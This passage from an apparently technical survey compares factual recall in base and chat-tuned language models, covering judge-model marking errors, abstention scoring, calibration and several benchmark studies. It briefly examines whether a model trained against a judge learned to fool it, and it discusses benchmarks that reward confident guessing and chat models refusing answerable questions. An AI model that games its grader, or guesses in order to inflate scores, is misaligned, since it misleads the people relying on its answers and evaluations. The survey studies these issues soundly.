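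*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B both to reward a model during reinforcement learning and to mark the final test. Overall agreement with people is not enough to show that such a judge is reliable, because the model could learn to get higher marks from it without becoming more accurate. The researchers therefore had people mark 200 answers to Natural Questions and TriviaQA, half from before the training and half from after it. The judge agreed with people on 92% of the answers, with 89% agreement before training and 95% after. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also found about 92% agreement on short answers.

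In all 16 disagreements, the judge had rejected an answer that people accepted. Yang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the model had not learned to fool the judge. But the sample contained only 80 wrong answers, so the judge could still accept up to about 4% of wrong answers in general. The larger problem is that the judge rejected 11 right answers before training and only five after, which inflates the measured improvement. The next table uses their counts for all six judges they compared with people.

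| Marker | Agreement with people | Accepted before training (of 100) | Accepted after training (of 100) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 56 | 64 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92% | 45 | 59 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.5% | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 41 | 47 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 51 | 60 | 9 |

GPT-5 agreed with people slightly less often than Qwen2.5-72B, but it measured the gain correctly because it rejected nine right answers in each half. The samples are small, and the drop in Qwen2.5-72B's wrong rejections from 11 to five could just about be chance. However, Yang and colleagues suggest that training made the answers more definite and easier to mark, and chat tuning could easily do the same.

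### Errors that remain

Long answers were a serious problem for early model judges. In the test by Kamalloo and colleagues, people rejected 86 of the answers InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples, and 47 of these contained claims that no source supported. As a judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, and GPT-4 accepted nine. This is why InstructGPT scored the answers given without examples higher than those given with examples, while people scored them lower. Newer judges may do better, but Yang and colleagues' check is little evidence of this, since they had asked for single, concise answers.

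Judges also bring in their own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced references with wrong names and tested whether judges still marked by them. On the open version of Natural Questions, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 69.8% when the new name was a random one of the same type, such as another person's. With a plausible wrong name, it fell only from 91.6% to 86.4%. GPT-5 was much more reliable, dropping from 98.4% to 95.7% with random names. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference.

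In an ordinary test this habit can help, for example when the reference wrongly says that a song is about Rihanna, but it also lets the judge's own mistakes affect the marks. Most references are right, so the effect on the average score is probably small.

Judges tend to follow the reference list too closely when it is incomplete. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that reference-based marking had rejected but that people found to be true. Judges that saw only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges that also saw retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Feng and colleagues' marker, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise uses evidence from Wikipedia. It searches with only the question, so a wrong answer cannot steer the search towards pages that seem to support it.

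### Which rules allow a base/chat comparison

Marking errors matter less if they affect both models equally. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy, *s* the share of its right answers that the marker rejects, and *l* the share of its wrong answers that the marker accepts. The measured score is then

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*l*.

If *s* and *l* are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − *s* − *l*). As long as *s* and *l* add up to less than 1, the difference shrinks but keeps its direction. If *s* or *l* differs between the models, their scores can differ even when they are equally accurate. Qwen2.5-72B rejected about 20% of right answers before training and 8% after. That difference would create a seven-point gap between two models that both answer 60% correctly.

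Feng and colleagues estimated both errors on 384 answers from five systems, including GPT-4 and the chat version of Bing. Some markers give partial credit, so the table shows the average credit each marker withholds from right answers and gives to wrong ones.

| Marker | Withheld from right answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Token F1 | 67% | 7% |
| Contains match | 28% | 6% |
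| Model judge, right or wrong only | 20% | 3% |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% |

The researchers sampled accepted and rejected answers separately, so the rates would be somewhat different in an ordinary run. If these rates held for both models, a true loss of four points after chat tuning would appear as a loss of about three points with the model judge and less than one with exact match.

Exact match and token F1 are unsuitable for comparing free-form answers, because the wordier model loses marks even when it gives the right fact. They become usable when both models see the same solved examples and answer in the same short form. Testers can check for remaining differences in wording by also computing contains match. With ten examples, exact match and contains match differed by 1.7 points for LLaMA and 3.7 for Vicuna, so about half of LLaMA's four-point lead under exact match may still come from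 wording.

Contains match can be used to compare two models if their answers are of similar length and neither lists alternatives. A tester can enforce both conditions with a short output limit. For a chat-tuned model answering in its normal style, a model judge is better, with the same judge and instructions used for both models. Scores from different marking rules are not comparable. InstructGPT's answers without examples in the prompt scored 12.6 under exact match and 77.1 under a judge.

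A judge also needs to be checked by hand on each model separately, since a single agreement figure can hide that it marks one model more strictly than another. If it rejects about 10% of right answers, measuring the difference in this rate between two models to within five percentage points takes roughly 280 right answers from each. People can save time by reading only the answers the judge rejected, since nearly all of its errors on short answers seem to be there.

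## Declining to answer

When answers are marked only as right or wrong, "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. This can skew a comparison between a base model and its chat-tuned version, because the base model tends to answer more often. In ordinary web text, an answer nearly always follows a question and "A:", so a base model nearly always produces one, and solved examples in the prompt strengthen the pattern. Developers often train chat-tuned models to admit when they are unsure. A chat-tuned model can therefore score lower on plain accuracy than its base model even if it knows just as much, because it no longer gets points from lucky guesses and half-remembered answers.

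### Three grades instead of two

SimpleQA's marking instructions use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply counts as not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, as in "I would need to look that up". Let *c*, *i* and *n* be the numbers of replies with these grades. Accuracy is *c* / (*c* + *i* + *n*), and accuracy when attempting is *c* / (*c* + *i*).

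Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard of a firm that tests models from many developers, also lists a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*i* + *n*).

The firm has a fourth grade for partial answers and includes them in the denominator. The name can mislead, because a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers were wrong.

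Here is an invented base/chat pair on 100 questions.

| | Base model | Chat-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 45 |
| Incorrect | 50 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 0 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy when attempting | 50% | 82% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 18% |

The chat-tuned model is five points worse than the base model by the first measure and far better by the other two. None of the three measures shows whether it lost any facts, because two explanations fit the table equally well. It may store everything the base model did and have declined five questions that it could have answered, along with 40 that it would have got wrong. Or it may have lost five facts in post-training and declined the questions about them.

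Accuracy when attempting and the hallucination rate are also easy to improve by saying less. A model that answers one question in 100, correctly, gets a perfect score on both. To discourage this, OpenAI also reported a single score for SimpleQA, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when attempting, which works out at

*F* = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*).

The base model in the example gets 50% and the chat-tuned model 58%. This score still rewards a lot of guessing. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator, and 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the score on average when its chance of being right is above *F*/2. A model scoring 58% gains on average from any guess that is more than 29% likely to be right.

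### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Its main score, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining a question neither adds nor subtracts points. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. The firm says it removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong.

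The table gives version 1.1 results from the leaderboard and from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). All the models ran at their highest or near-highest reasoning settings. The two figures marked "about" follow from the other columns, since the net score equals accuracy minus the product of the hallucination rate and the share of questions not answered correctly.

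| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% | – |

The November article gives no accuracy percentages, but it ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2.

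Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, according to both Artificial Analysis's announcement and its leaderboard. Some reports give 4.2%, probably because they confused Carbon with Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had released a month earlier and which has a rate of 4%. The difference is too large to be due to chance, since Carbon failed to answer about 1,260 questions correctly, which puts the margin of error on its rate under two points.

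Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Fable's accuracy was 20 percentage points higher, and it answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 2% for Argon. Fable may store many more of these facts, but the gap in accuracy doesn't establish that, because Argon declined or only partly answered about half of the questions. If Argon could have answered 40% of those correctly, its accuracy would have matched Fable's.

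Results for Google's models suggest that a model that declines more often may also give fewer correct answers. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy stayed at about 53%. Wrong answers therefore fell from roughly 41% of all questions to 24%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the same set, with accuracy five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Argon scores 23 points higher on the firm's overall index, so it is unlikely to have stored fewer facts. More likely, it declined some questions that it could have answered. These are separate models, though, and Google may have changed the pre-training data as well.

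Hallucination rates from the two versions of the test aren't comparable. When the questions changed, Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's went from 51% to 50%. Faulty reference answers may be part of the reason, because a few of them make a big difference to the rate of a model that rarely answers wrongly. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how many questions it corrected.

The firm tests every model with instructions and no solved examples, which suits chat-tuned models. Its figures therefore measure how often chat-tuned models decline, but not how their base models would do.

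### Confidence before and after human feedback

A model can decline the questions it would get wrong only if something in its computation separates likely right answers from likely wrong ones. One sign of this is calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Out of 100 answers to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 70%, about 70 are correct.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI measured the accuracy and calibration of the base and chat-tuned models. On the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams, the base model scored 73.7% on average, and the version after reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 74.0%. OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, using the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A to D as its confidence.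 The base model was highly calibrated, but the match between probability and accuracy was clearly worse after post-training.

Models can't decline to answer a multiple-choice question, which makes the exam comparison fair in a way that many later ones are not. The result is less relevant to recall, though, because recognising the right option is easier than producing it, and many exam questions require reasoning. The GPT-4 figures are evidence that post-training can leave exam scores unchanged, but not that it always does, since the result is old and post-training has grown since.

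Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can harm a model's calibration without making it forget anything. Pre-training rewards accurate probabilities. If a sentence continues one way in 60% of cases and another way in 40%, the base model does best by predicting exactly that. Now suppose a model in reinforcement learning has two candidate answers, with chances of 60% and 40% of being right. If it samples them in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, which makes the model overconfident because that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

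A 2022 experiment at Anthropic supports this account. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the calibration. Changing the temperature can't alter how a model ranks its answers, so most of the useful information must still have been in the probabilities.

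Asking a model to state its confidence is less dependable. In OpenAI's 2024 SimpleQA tests, models were right more often when they stated a higher percentage, but they consistently overstated their chances of being right.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that ordinary training and testing produce guessing at two stages. The first is pre-training. A base model that always produces an answer, and whose probabilities match its training data, has to make errors on facts it could not learn reliably. Their example is birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could use to fill the gaps. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

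The second stage is about why post-training doesn't fix the problem. Under right-or-wrong marking, declining scores zero, while a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average. Even a random birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nearly all of the popular benchmarks they examined use this marking, so tuning a model to do well on them encourages it to guess.

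OpenAI illustrated the point with two of its own models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. Its hallucination rate is 99%, against 33% for the newer model.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess then gains on average if

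*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) > 0,

and this simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 50%, the deduction is one point, which gives the same result as the net score in AA-Omniscience. With a threshold of 75%, it is three points. In the invented pair above, the base model would score 50 − 150 = −100 at that threshold and the chat-tuned model 45 − 30 = 15.

There is now some evidence on whether changing how tests are scored changes the models. Artificial Analysis has included AA-Omniscience in its widely watched overall index since at least February 2026. In the current version, accuracy counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Under these weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results gains from a guess only if it is more than about 58% sure. Google's models have become much more cautious over the year. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's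 strongest models still give a wrong answer, rather than declining, on half or more of the questions they don't get right, so the penalty alone has not been enough. Kalai and colleagues could fairly reply that this is one test among many and that the others still reward guessing.

Penalties for wrong answers are useful for choosing an assistant, but a tester comparing the facts that base and chat models store should not use them. A base model that can't decline to answer gets a very low score under them, however much it knows.

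### A base model can decline too

Base models tend to answer every question, partly because of the prompt. Khalil and Mourad worked on a task in which nearly 20% of the test questions had no valid answer, such as one asking for the city where Barack Obama died. A system got full marks on that question for an empty answer and no marks for naming a city.

The researchers gave their base model, Gemma 3 27B, a prompt of solved examples. For questions that could have an empty answer, about a third of the examples ended in "none". For places of death, the unfinished line also included an instruction to put "none" if the person was alive. They then sampled 128 continuations for each question and kept a city only if it appeared in at least 40% of them. If no city did, the system gave an empty answer. The researchers fitted these thresholds on training questions. They also ran a separate check first,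 and if all 16 of its samples indicated that the person was alive, the system skipped the question about the city.

Across the whole task, 72.2% of the system's empty answers were correct, and it gave an empty answer to 89.2% of the questions that should have had one. With 475 test questions, that is about 115 empty answers, about 83 of them correct. The model had no post-training, so a base model can evidently decline when its prompt shows declining as a normal outcome.

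These numbers combine two kinds of empty answer. In one, the model may know that no answer exists, for example because the person is still alive and so has no city of death. In the other, the 128 samples were scattered over many cities, which is closer to "I don't know". The task gives credit only for the first kind. Some 32 empty answers were wrong because an answer existed, though in many of these cases the model may have been right to be unsure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a base model can abstain on request, but weaker evidence that it knows when it doesn't know.

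The tester also chooses the share of "none" examples in the prompt. A base model will probably decline more often when there are more of them, so its abstention rate depends on both the model and the prompt.

### Making both models answer

The simplest way to compare the facts stored in the two models is to remove the option to decline. A few-shot prompt in which every example has an answer already does this for the base model. The chat-tuned model should get the same examples and an instruction such as "Always give your single best guess, even if you are unsure". With open models, the tester can also begin the reply with words such as "The answer is" and let the model continue.

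In the invented pair, the chat-tuned model answered 45 questions correctly and declined 45. If it gets five of the declined questions right when it has to answer, its total is 50, the same as the base model's, and there is no sign of a loss. If it gets none of them right, the five-point gap is real under this prompt. It could also get ten right and overtake the base model. Some of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, but the base model's score already includes lucky guesses too.

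Some chat-tuned models still decline questions despite the instruction, sometimes even when they could recall the answer. For example, a model may refuse a question about a private person or one that resembles a request for medical advice. Testers should therefore report the number of remaining refusals for each model and examine the questions refused. Refusals can explain a five-point gap if they make up 10% of replies, but not if they make up 1%. The *PROOF* results suggest that the instruction may also change more than the willingness to answer. Using it together with the solved examples limits that risk.

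A second method has both models decline the same share of questions. The tester ranks each model's answers by confidence, measured for instance by an answer's probability or by how often it recurs in repeated samples, and compares accuracy on the same share of questions, keeping each model's most confident answers. In the example, the chat-tuned model attempted 55 questions and got 82% right. If the base model's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, its 55 most confident answers would include all 50 of its right ones, making its accuracy 91%. A real base model would do worse than that, and its accuracy could be above or below the chat-tuned model's 82%.

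This method uses only how the answers rank by confidence, so overconfidence alone doesn't distort the result. The score depends on both how many facts a model can produce and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so a chat-tuned model can score lower because of either. Requiring an answer to every question measures only the first, which makes it the better choice for testing whether a model retained a fact after post-training.

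## Scores of base and chat-tuned versions compared

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training only teaches a model how to talk to users. If this is true, a base model and its chat-tuned version should get about the same closed-book score.

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with five other tuned models on 300 prompts. They rated its reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that "almost all knowledge in large language models is learned during pretraining".

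LIMA's knowledge must have come almost entirely from pre-training, since 750,000 tokens of tuning data can't hold many facts. But the study included no closed-book test and did not compare LIMA with the untuned LLaMA. If LIMA had lost 5% of its facts in tuning, crowd workers comparing replies to general requests would hardly have noticed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that the experiment mainly measured chat style, which takes mostly cosmetic changes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge".

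*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. It compared tuned models with base models given only the superficial part, on tests of mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. That part explained much of the improvement, especially in safety, but not all of it.

If the hypothesis is right, closed-book scores won't rise much from facts learned in tuning. The hypothesis is less informative about losses, because a model could learn nothing new in tuning and still forget some of what it knew.

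### Two early comparisons

The FLAN project compared LaMDA-PT, Google's 137-billion-parameter base model, with versions tuned on instructions, called FLAN. For the closed-book tests, it used a version tuned without any closed-book question sets. FLAN received plain instructions without solved examples, while LaMDA-PT received the prompts written for GPT-3 because it could not follow instructions.

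*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* reports that, across all its tasks, FLAN generally beat LaMDA-PT when neither model was given examples. When LaMDA-PT was given examples, FLAN was comparable or better. A few examples therefore gave the base model much of the gain that tuning did.

The researchers also tuned models of five sizes and tested them on closed-book questions, common-sense questions and inference problems that were not used in the tuning. Tuning raised the average score for models with 68 billion or more parameters but lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggest that the 40 or so tuning tasks used up the smaller models' capacity. The average mixes facts with other skills, so it can't show that the small models lost facts. Later models of about 8 billion parameters have gone through much longer tuning with no general loss, so capacity is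 unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) gave four pairs of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models an open-book test on the open version of Natural Questions and on TriviaQA. Each prompt contained one to ten retrieved Wikipedia passages and an instruction to extract the answer from them, or to reply "NO-RES" if they did not contain it. The models used greedy decoding, and a response counted as correct if it contained a reference answer.

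The base models outperformed the chat-tuned versions by 20% on average. Given one passage per question, Llama 2 7B scored 55.9 on TriviaQA. Its chat version scored 32.6 without its chat template and 23.4 with it.

Most of that gap probably comes from the set-up. On Natural Questions, the chat version with its template never scored above 3.4, far too low to reflect what it could read or remember. Cuconasu and colleagues found that models using their templates gave long replies even when told to be brief, so the 15-token limit on Natural Questions probably cut many of them off before the answer. Without its template, the tuned Llama 3 instead produced random text when the prompt was short, and scored 2.6 on TriviaQA with two passages but 58.6 with ten.

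The tuned models also declined to answer more often, as instructed. When the single passage lacked the answer, Llama 2's base model seldom replied "NO-RES", but the chat version did so 30% of the time instead of trying to answer from memory.

One measurement in the study is relevant to closed-book recall. The researchers counted how often Llama 2 7B gave the accepted answer when none of the passages in the prompt contained it, so the answer probably came from the weights. The base model did this more often than the chat version, even when the prompt no longer offered the option to decline. But a model trained to follow instructions may rely more on the unhelpful passages, which would lower its score here but not in a closed-book test.

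### Two pairs on TriviaQA

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) studies how a model's internal activity reveals its errors. As part of that work, the researchers tested two pairs of base and chat-tuned models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, without giving them any documents. Each model received the question with at most a short instruction, in a prompt suited to its type, and could answer at any length. An answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer before any wrong one. The researchers checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases.

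The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly under three ways of choosing an answer. For the last two columns, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Greedy decoding | A random one of 30 samples | Most common of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 63 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 63 | 64 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 66 | 58 | 68 |
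| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 69 | 67 | 71 |

Under greedy decoding, the Mistral models tie and the tuned Llama leads its base version by three points. With a single random sample, the tuned models lead by ten and nine points. Sampling lowers the base models' scores by eight or nine points but hardly changes the tuned models' scores, as expected if tuning makes a model more confident in its first choice. A tester who sampled once from each model could conclude that tuning had added many facts, though most of the lead disappears under greedy decoding.

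Llama's three-point lead is probably overstated too. Orgad and colleagues left out questions when the model refused to answer or when they could not find a definite answer in its reply, and tuned models produce more such replies. In a separate check on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, each model had to extract a short answer from its own longer replies. This worked for 99% of replies from both base models, 96% from the tuned Mistral and 95% from the tuned Llama.

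If the main test left out replies at those rates and all of them were wrong, the scores would be about 65 for base Llama and 66 for tuned Llama, and about 62 for base Mistral and 60 for tuned Mistral. This correction is rough, since some of those failures were probably extraction mistakes, but it reduces the tuned models' small lead to a tie.

Tuning barely changed the number of trivia questions the models could answer, but it had a much larger effect on arithmetic. On a set of math word problems, greedy accuracy rose from 25% to 55% for Mistral and from 30% to 89% for Llama.

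### Facts without questions

Wu and colleagues compared more models than anyone else discussed here. Their prompt lists 50 pairs of names and answers for one type of fact and ends with a name that needs an answer. For dates of birth, it might begin "Albert Einstein 14 March 1879 Ernest Rutherford 30 August 1871" and end with "Max Planck". The prompt contains no question, so the model has to infer from the pattern that a date of birth comes next.

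For each fact, the researchers took 100 possible answers, the right one and 99 drawn from other facts of the same type. They calculated the probability the model gives each answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and counted the fact as known if the right answer came first. A blind guess succeeds 1% of the time. This method removes most of the marking problems because the model doesn't have to write an answer such as a date, so it can't lose points by being wordy or declining.

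The test used 20,000 facts of 50 types from T-REx, a dataset that matches Wikidata facts to Wikipedia summaries. It covered 35 base models and 14 tuned ones. The table shows the 13 comparisons for which the researchers give both scores. The last column is a measure of overlap, explained below.

| Base model | Tuned version | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Change | Subsumption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
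| Llama 7B | Vicuna | 69.9 | 69.3 | −0.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 13B | Vicuna | 77.0 | 73.5 | −3.5 | 85.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Chat | 74.1 | 71.2 | −2.9 | 80.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna | 74.1 | 66.4 | −7.7 | 79.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | Chat | 77.1 | 74.8 | −2.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | Vicuna | 77.1 | 69.2 | −7.9 | 80.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | Chat | 84.6 | 73.9 | −10.7 | 81.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Instruct | 79.3 | 63.9 | −15.4 | 79.3 |
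| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 79.3 | 75.0 | −4.3 | 86.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous-Hermes, supervised fine-tuning only | 83.2 | 83.5 | +0.3 | 92.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Nous-Hermes, with preference training | 83.2 | 81.7 | −1.5 | 91.1 |
| Gemma 2B | Instruct | 66.6 | 48.8 | −17.8 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 7B | Instruct | 74.9 | 51.1 | −23.8 | 55.7 |

Twelve of the 13 tuned versions scored lower than their base models. The median loss is 4.3 points, but the losses range from almost nothing to nearly 24. They seem to depend as much on who did the tuning as on the base model. The version of Mistral 7B tuned by its own developer scored 15 points lower than the base model, while OpenHermes, a version tuned by an outside group, scored four points lower.

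A net loss can hide facts that changed in both directions, so the researchers also calculated a subsumption rate. For two models, it is the share of one model's correct answers that the other model also gets right:

subsumption rate = (facts both models get right) / (facts the first model gets right).

Wu and colleagues used this measure to test whether tuning adds facts, with the tuned model as the first model and the base model as the second. They say the high rates in the table mean that the base model already knew most of what the tuned model knows.

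The published numbers do not fit that order. Llama 2 70B got 84.6% of all the facts right, and it should do better on the facts its chat version knows, since the two share their pre-training. Yet the published rate for those facts is 81.1%. The mismatch is larger for Gemma 7B, with a published rate of 55.7% against 74.9% on all the facts.

The figures make sense if the rate is the share of the base model's facts that the tuned version still gets right. On that reading, the chat version of Llama 2 70B kept 81% of what the base model knew. Across all 20,000 facts, it lost about 16 percentage points and gained about five, for a net loss of 10.7. The loss and gain are approximate because the published rate is an average over the 50 types of fact. This correction strengthens the paper's conclusion, because the base model then also knows about 93% of the facts that the chat version gets right.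 The other 7% may not be new knowledge either, since some will be lucky choices among plausible options.

Mixtral 8x7B is the one base model that a tuned version beat. By the same arithmetic, its fine-tuned version lost about six points on questions the base model got right and gained about six on questions it got wrong. The overlap is worth calculating because the total score hardly changed, even though one version was right and the other wrong on roughly one fact in eight.

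Some of the 50 types are also too easy to measure knowledge. Average accuracy across all the models was 99% on publication dates and 12% on "student of". Publication dates were the best type even for Pythia-70M, whose 70 million parameters can't store the dates of hundreds of publications, so something about the options must reveal the answer. A model that lost knowledge in chat tuning could still answer the easy types, so including them makes the gaps in the table smaller than they would be on harder types alone.

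### Whether the list prompt disadvantages tuned models

A bare list of names and dates is much closer to the text that base models continue than to a chat-tuned model's recent training data, where almost every input had a user's turn and an assistant's turn. Wu and colleagues tested their list prompt on four base models, which picked the right option 78% of the time with the list and 71% with sentences written by people. No similar check shows that the list is the best prompt for a tuned model, or even a good one.

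Ranking the options reduces the effect of a tuned model's tendency to begin with "The answer is", because that tendency lowers the probability of all 100 options equally. But the model still has to work out from 50 pairs what the list is about. If tuning weakens that ability, the model will choose badly even on facts it could state if asked directly.

The two Mistral results suggest that something like this happens. On TriviaQA, the tuned version and its base model both scored 63%. On the list test, a tuned version from the same developer scored 15 points lower than its base model. The two studies may have used different releases of the tuned model, and TriviaQA's clues may make its questions easier. Even so, losing nearly a fifth of the facts the base model could produce should have lowered the TriviaQA score at least slightly.

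The missing experiment is to ask the tuned models about the same 20,000 facts, phrased as questions in their own chat template with the same 100 options, and measure how much of the gap remains.

### The instruction tax

Khalil and Mourad tested tuned models through both interfaces to choose one for the AKBC 2026 shared task, a competition in which a model of up to 32 billion parameters has to complete facts from memory. In a quick probe, they asked for the areas of 100 places, such as lakes. They tried several wordings, sampled each 8 to 12 times and took the most common answer, which they counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true area. The table shows the percentage correct with each model's best wording.

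| Pair | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, completion prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 58 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 32 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 66 | 63 |

The researchers call the gap between the base and tuned models' scores the "instruction tax". For Gemma 3 27B it is about 30 points. The tuned model gained only one point when prompted in its own template instead of with the completion prompt, so the prompt format explains little of the gap. Gemma 2 27B has the same number of parameters, but its gap is only eight points. The researchers therefore attribute the larger gap to the particular tuning run and not to tuning in general.

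The competition covered six types of fact and gave partial credit for incomplete lists of answers. The base Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 overall with completion prompts, and the tuned version scored 0.568 with its chat template.

| Fact | Test rows | Tuned, chat system | Base, completion system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a place | 100 | 0.617 | 0.820 | 0.203 |
| Seating capacity of a venue | 100 | 0.160 | 0.316 | 0.156 |
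| City where a person died | 100 | 0.480 | 0.570 | 0.090 |
| Stock exchanges listing a company | 100 | 0.784 | 0.872 | 0.088 |
| Winners of an award | 10 | 0.271 | 0.338 | 0.067 |
| Countries bordering a country | 67 | 0.946 | 0.958 | 0.012 |

The gap is smallest for borders, which are common knowledge, and largest for areas and capacities, numbers that the training text may state only a few times. Declining to answer can't explain the two largest gaps, because every question about an area or a capacity has an answer. It may explain part of the gap for deaths, where the right answer is often empty.

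The researchers gave the tuned model the more elaborate of the two systems, with a detailed prompt, six solved examples, hints that varied from sample to sample, and a yes/no check of each candidate answer. This favors the tuned model in one sense, but it also means that the 0.116 reflects differences in the systems' design as well as in the models' weights.

To isolate the effect of the weights, the researchers ran all eight models, four base and four tuned, through the same completion system and refitted its thresholds where needed. Switching from base to tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral Nemo, and did not change it for Gemma 2 27B. About 0.03 of the original gap for Gemma 3 27B therefore came from the chat system and not the weights.

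Judging by the Gemma 2 result, a tuned model can answer a completion prompt with solved examples without scoring lower than its base version, so this kind of prompt does not by itself cause a loss. That makes it harder to blame the prompt for the Gemma 3 losses. The list prompt used by Wu and colleagues, which leaves out the words that specify what is being asked, could still lower scores.

The study's main weakness is its narrow range of facts. All six types come from a structured database, two are numbers, and none of the test items is an ordinary question like those in Natural Questions or TriviaQA. The probe table shows areas, the type with the largest gap, so its 30-point figure is the worst case. Across all six types, the loss from the weights is less than a third of that.

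### How much of a gap is noise

A probe with 100 questions gives an imprecise score. If a model's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 100 questions, the standard error of a score is 3.2 points at 88% and 4.9 points at 59%. The eight-point gap for Gemma 2 is the difference between two such scores. If their errors were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 6.6 points, so a gap of eight could easily arise by chance.

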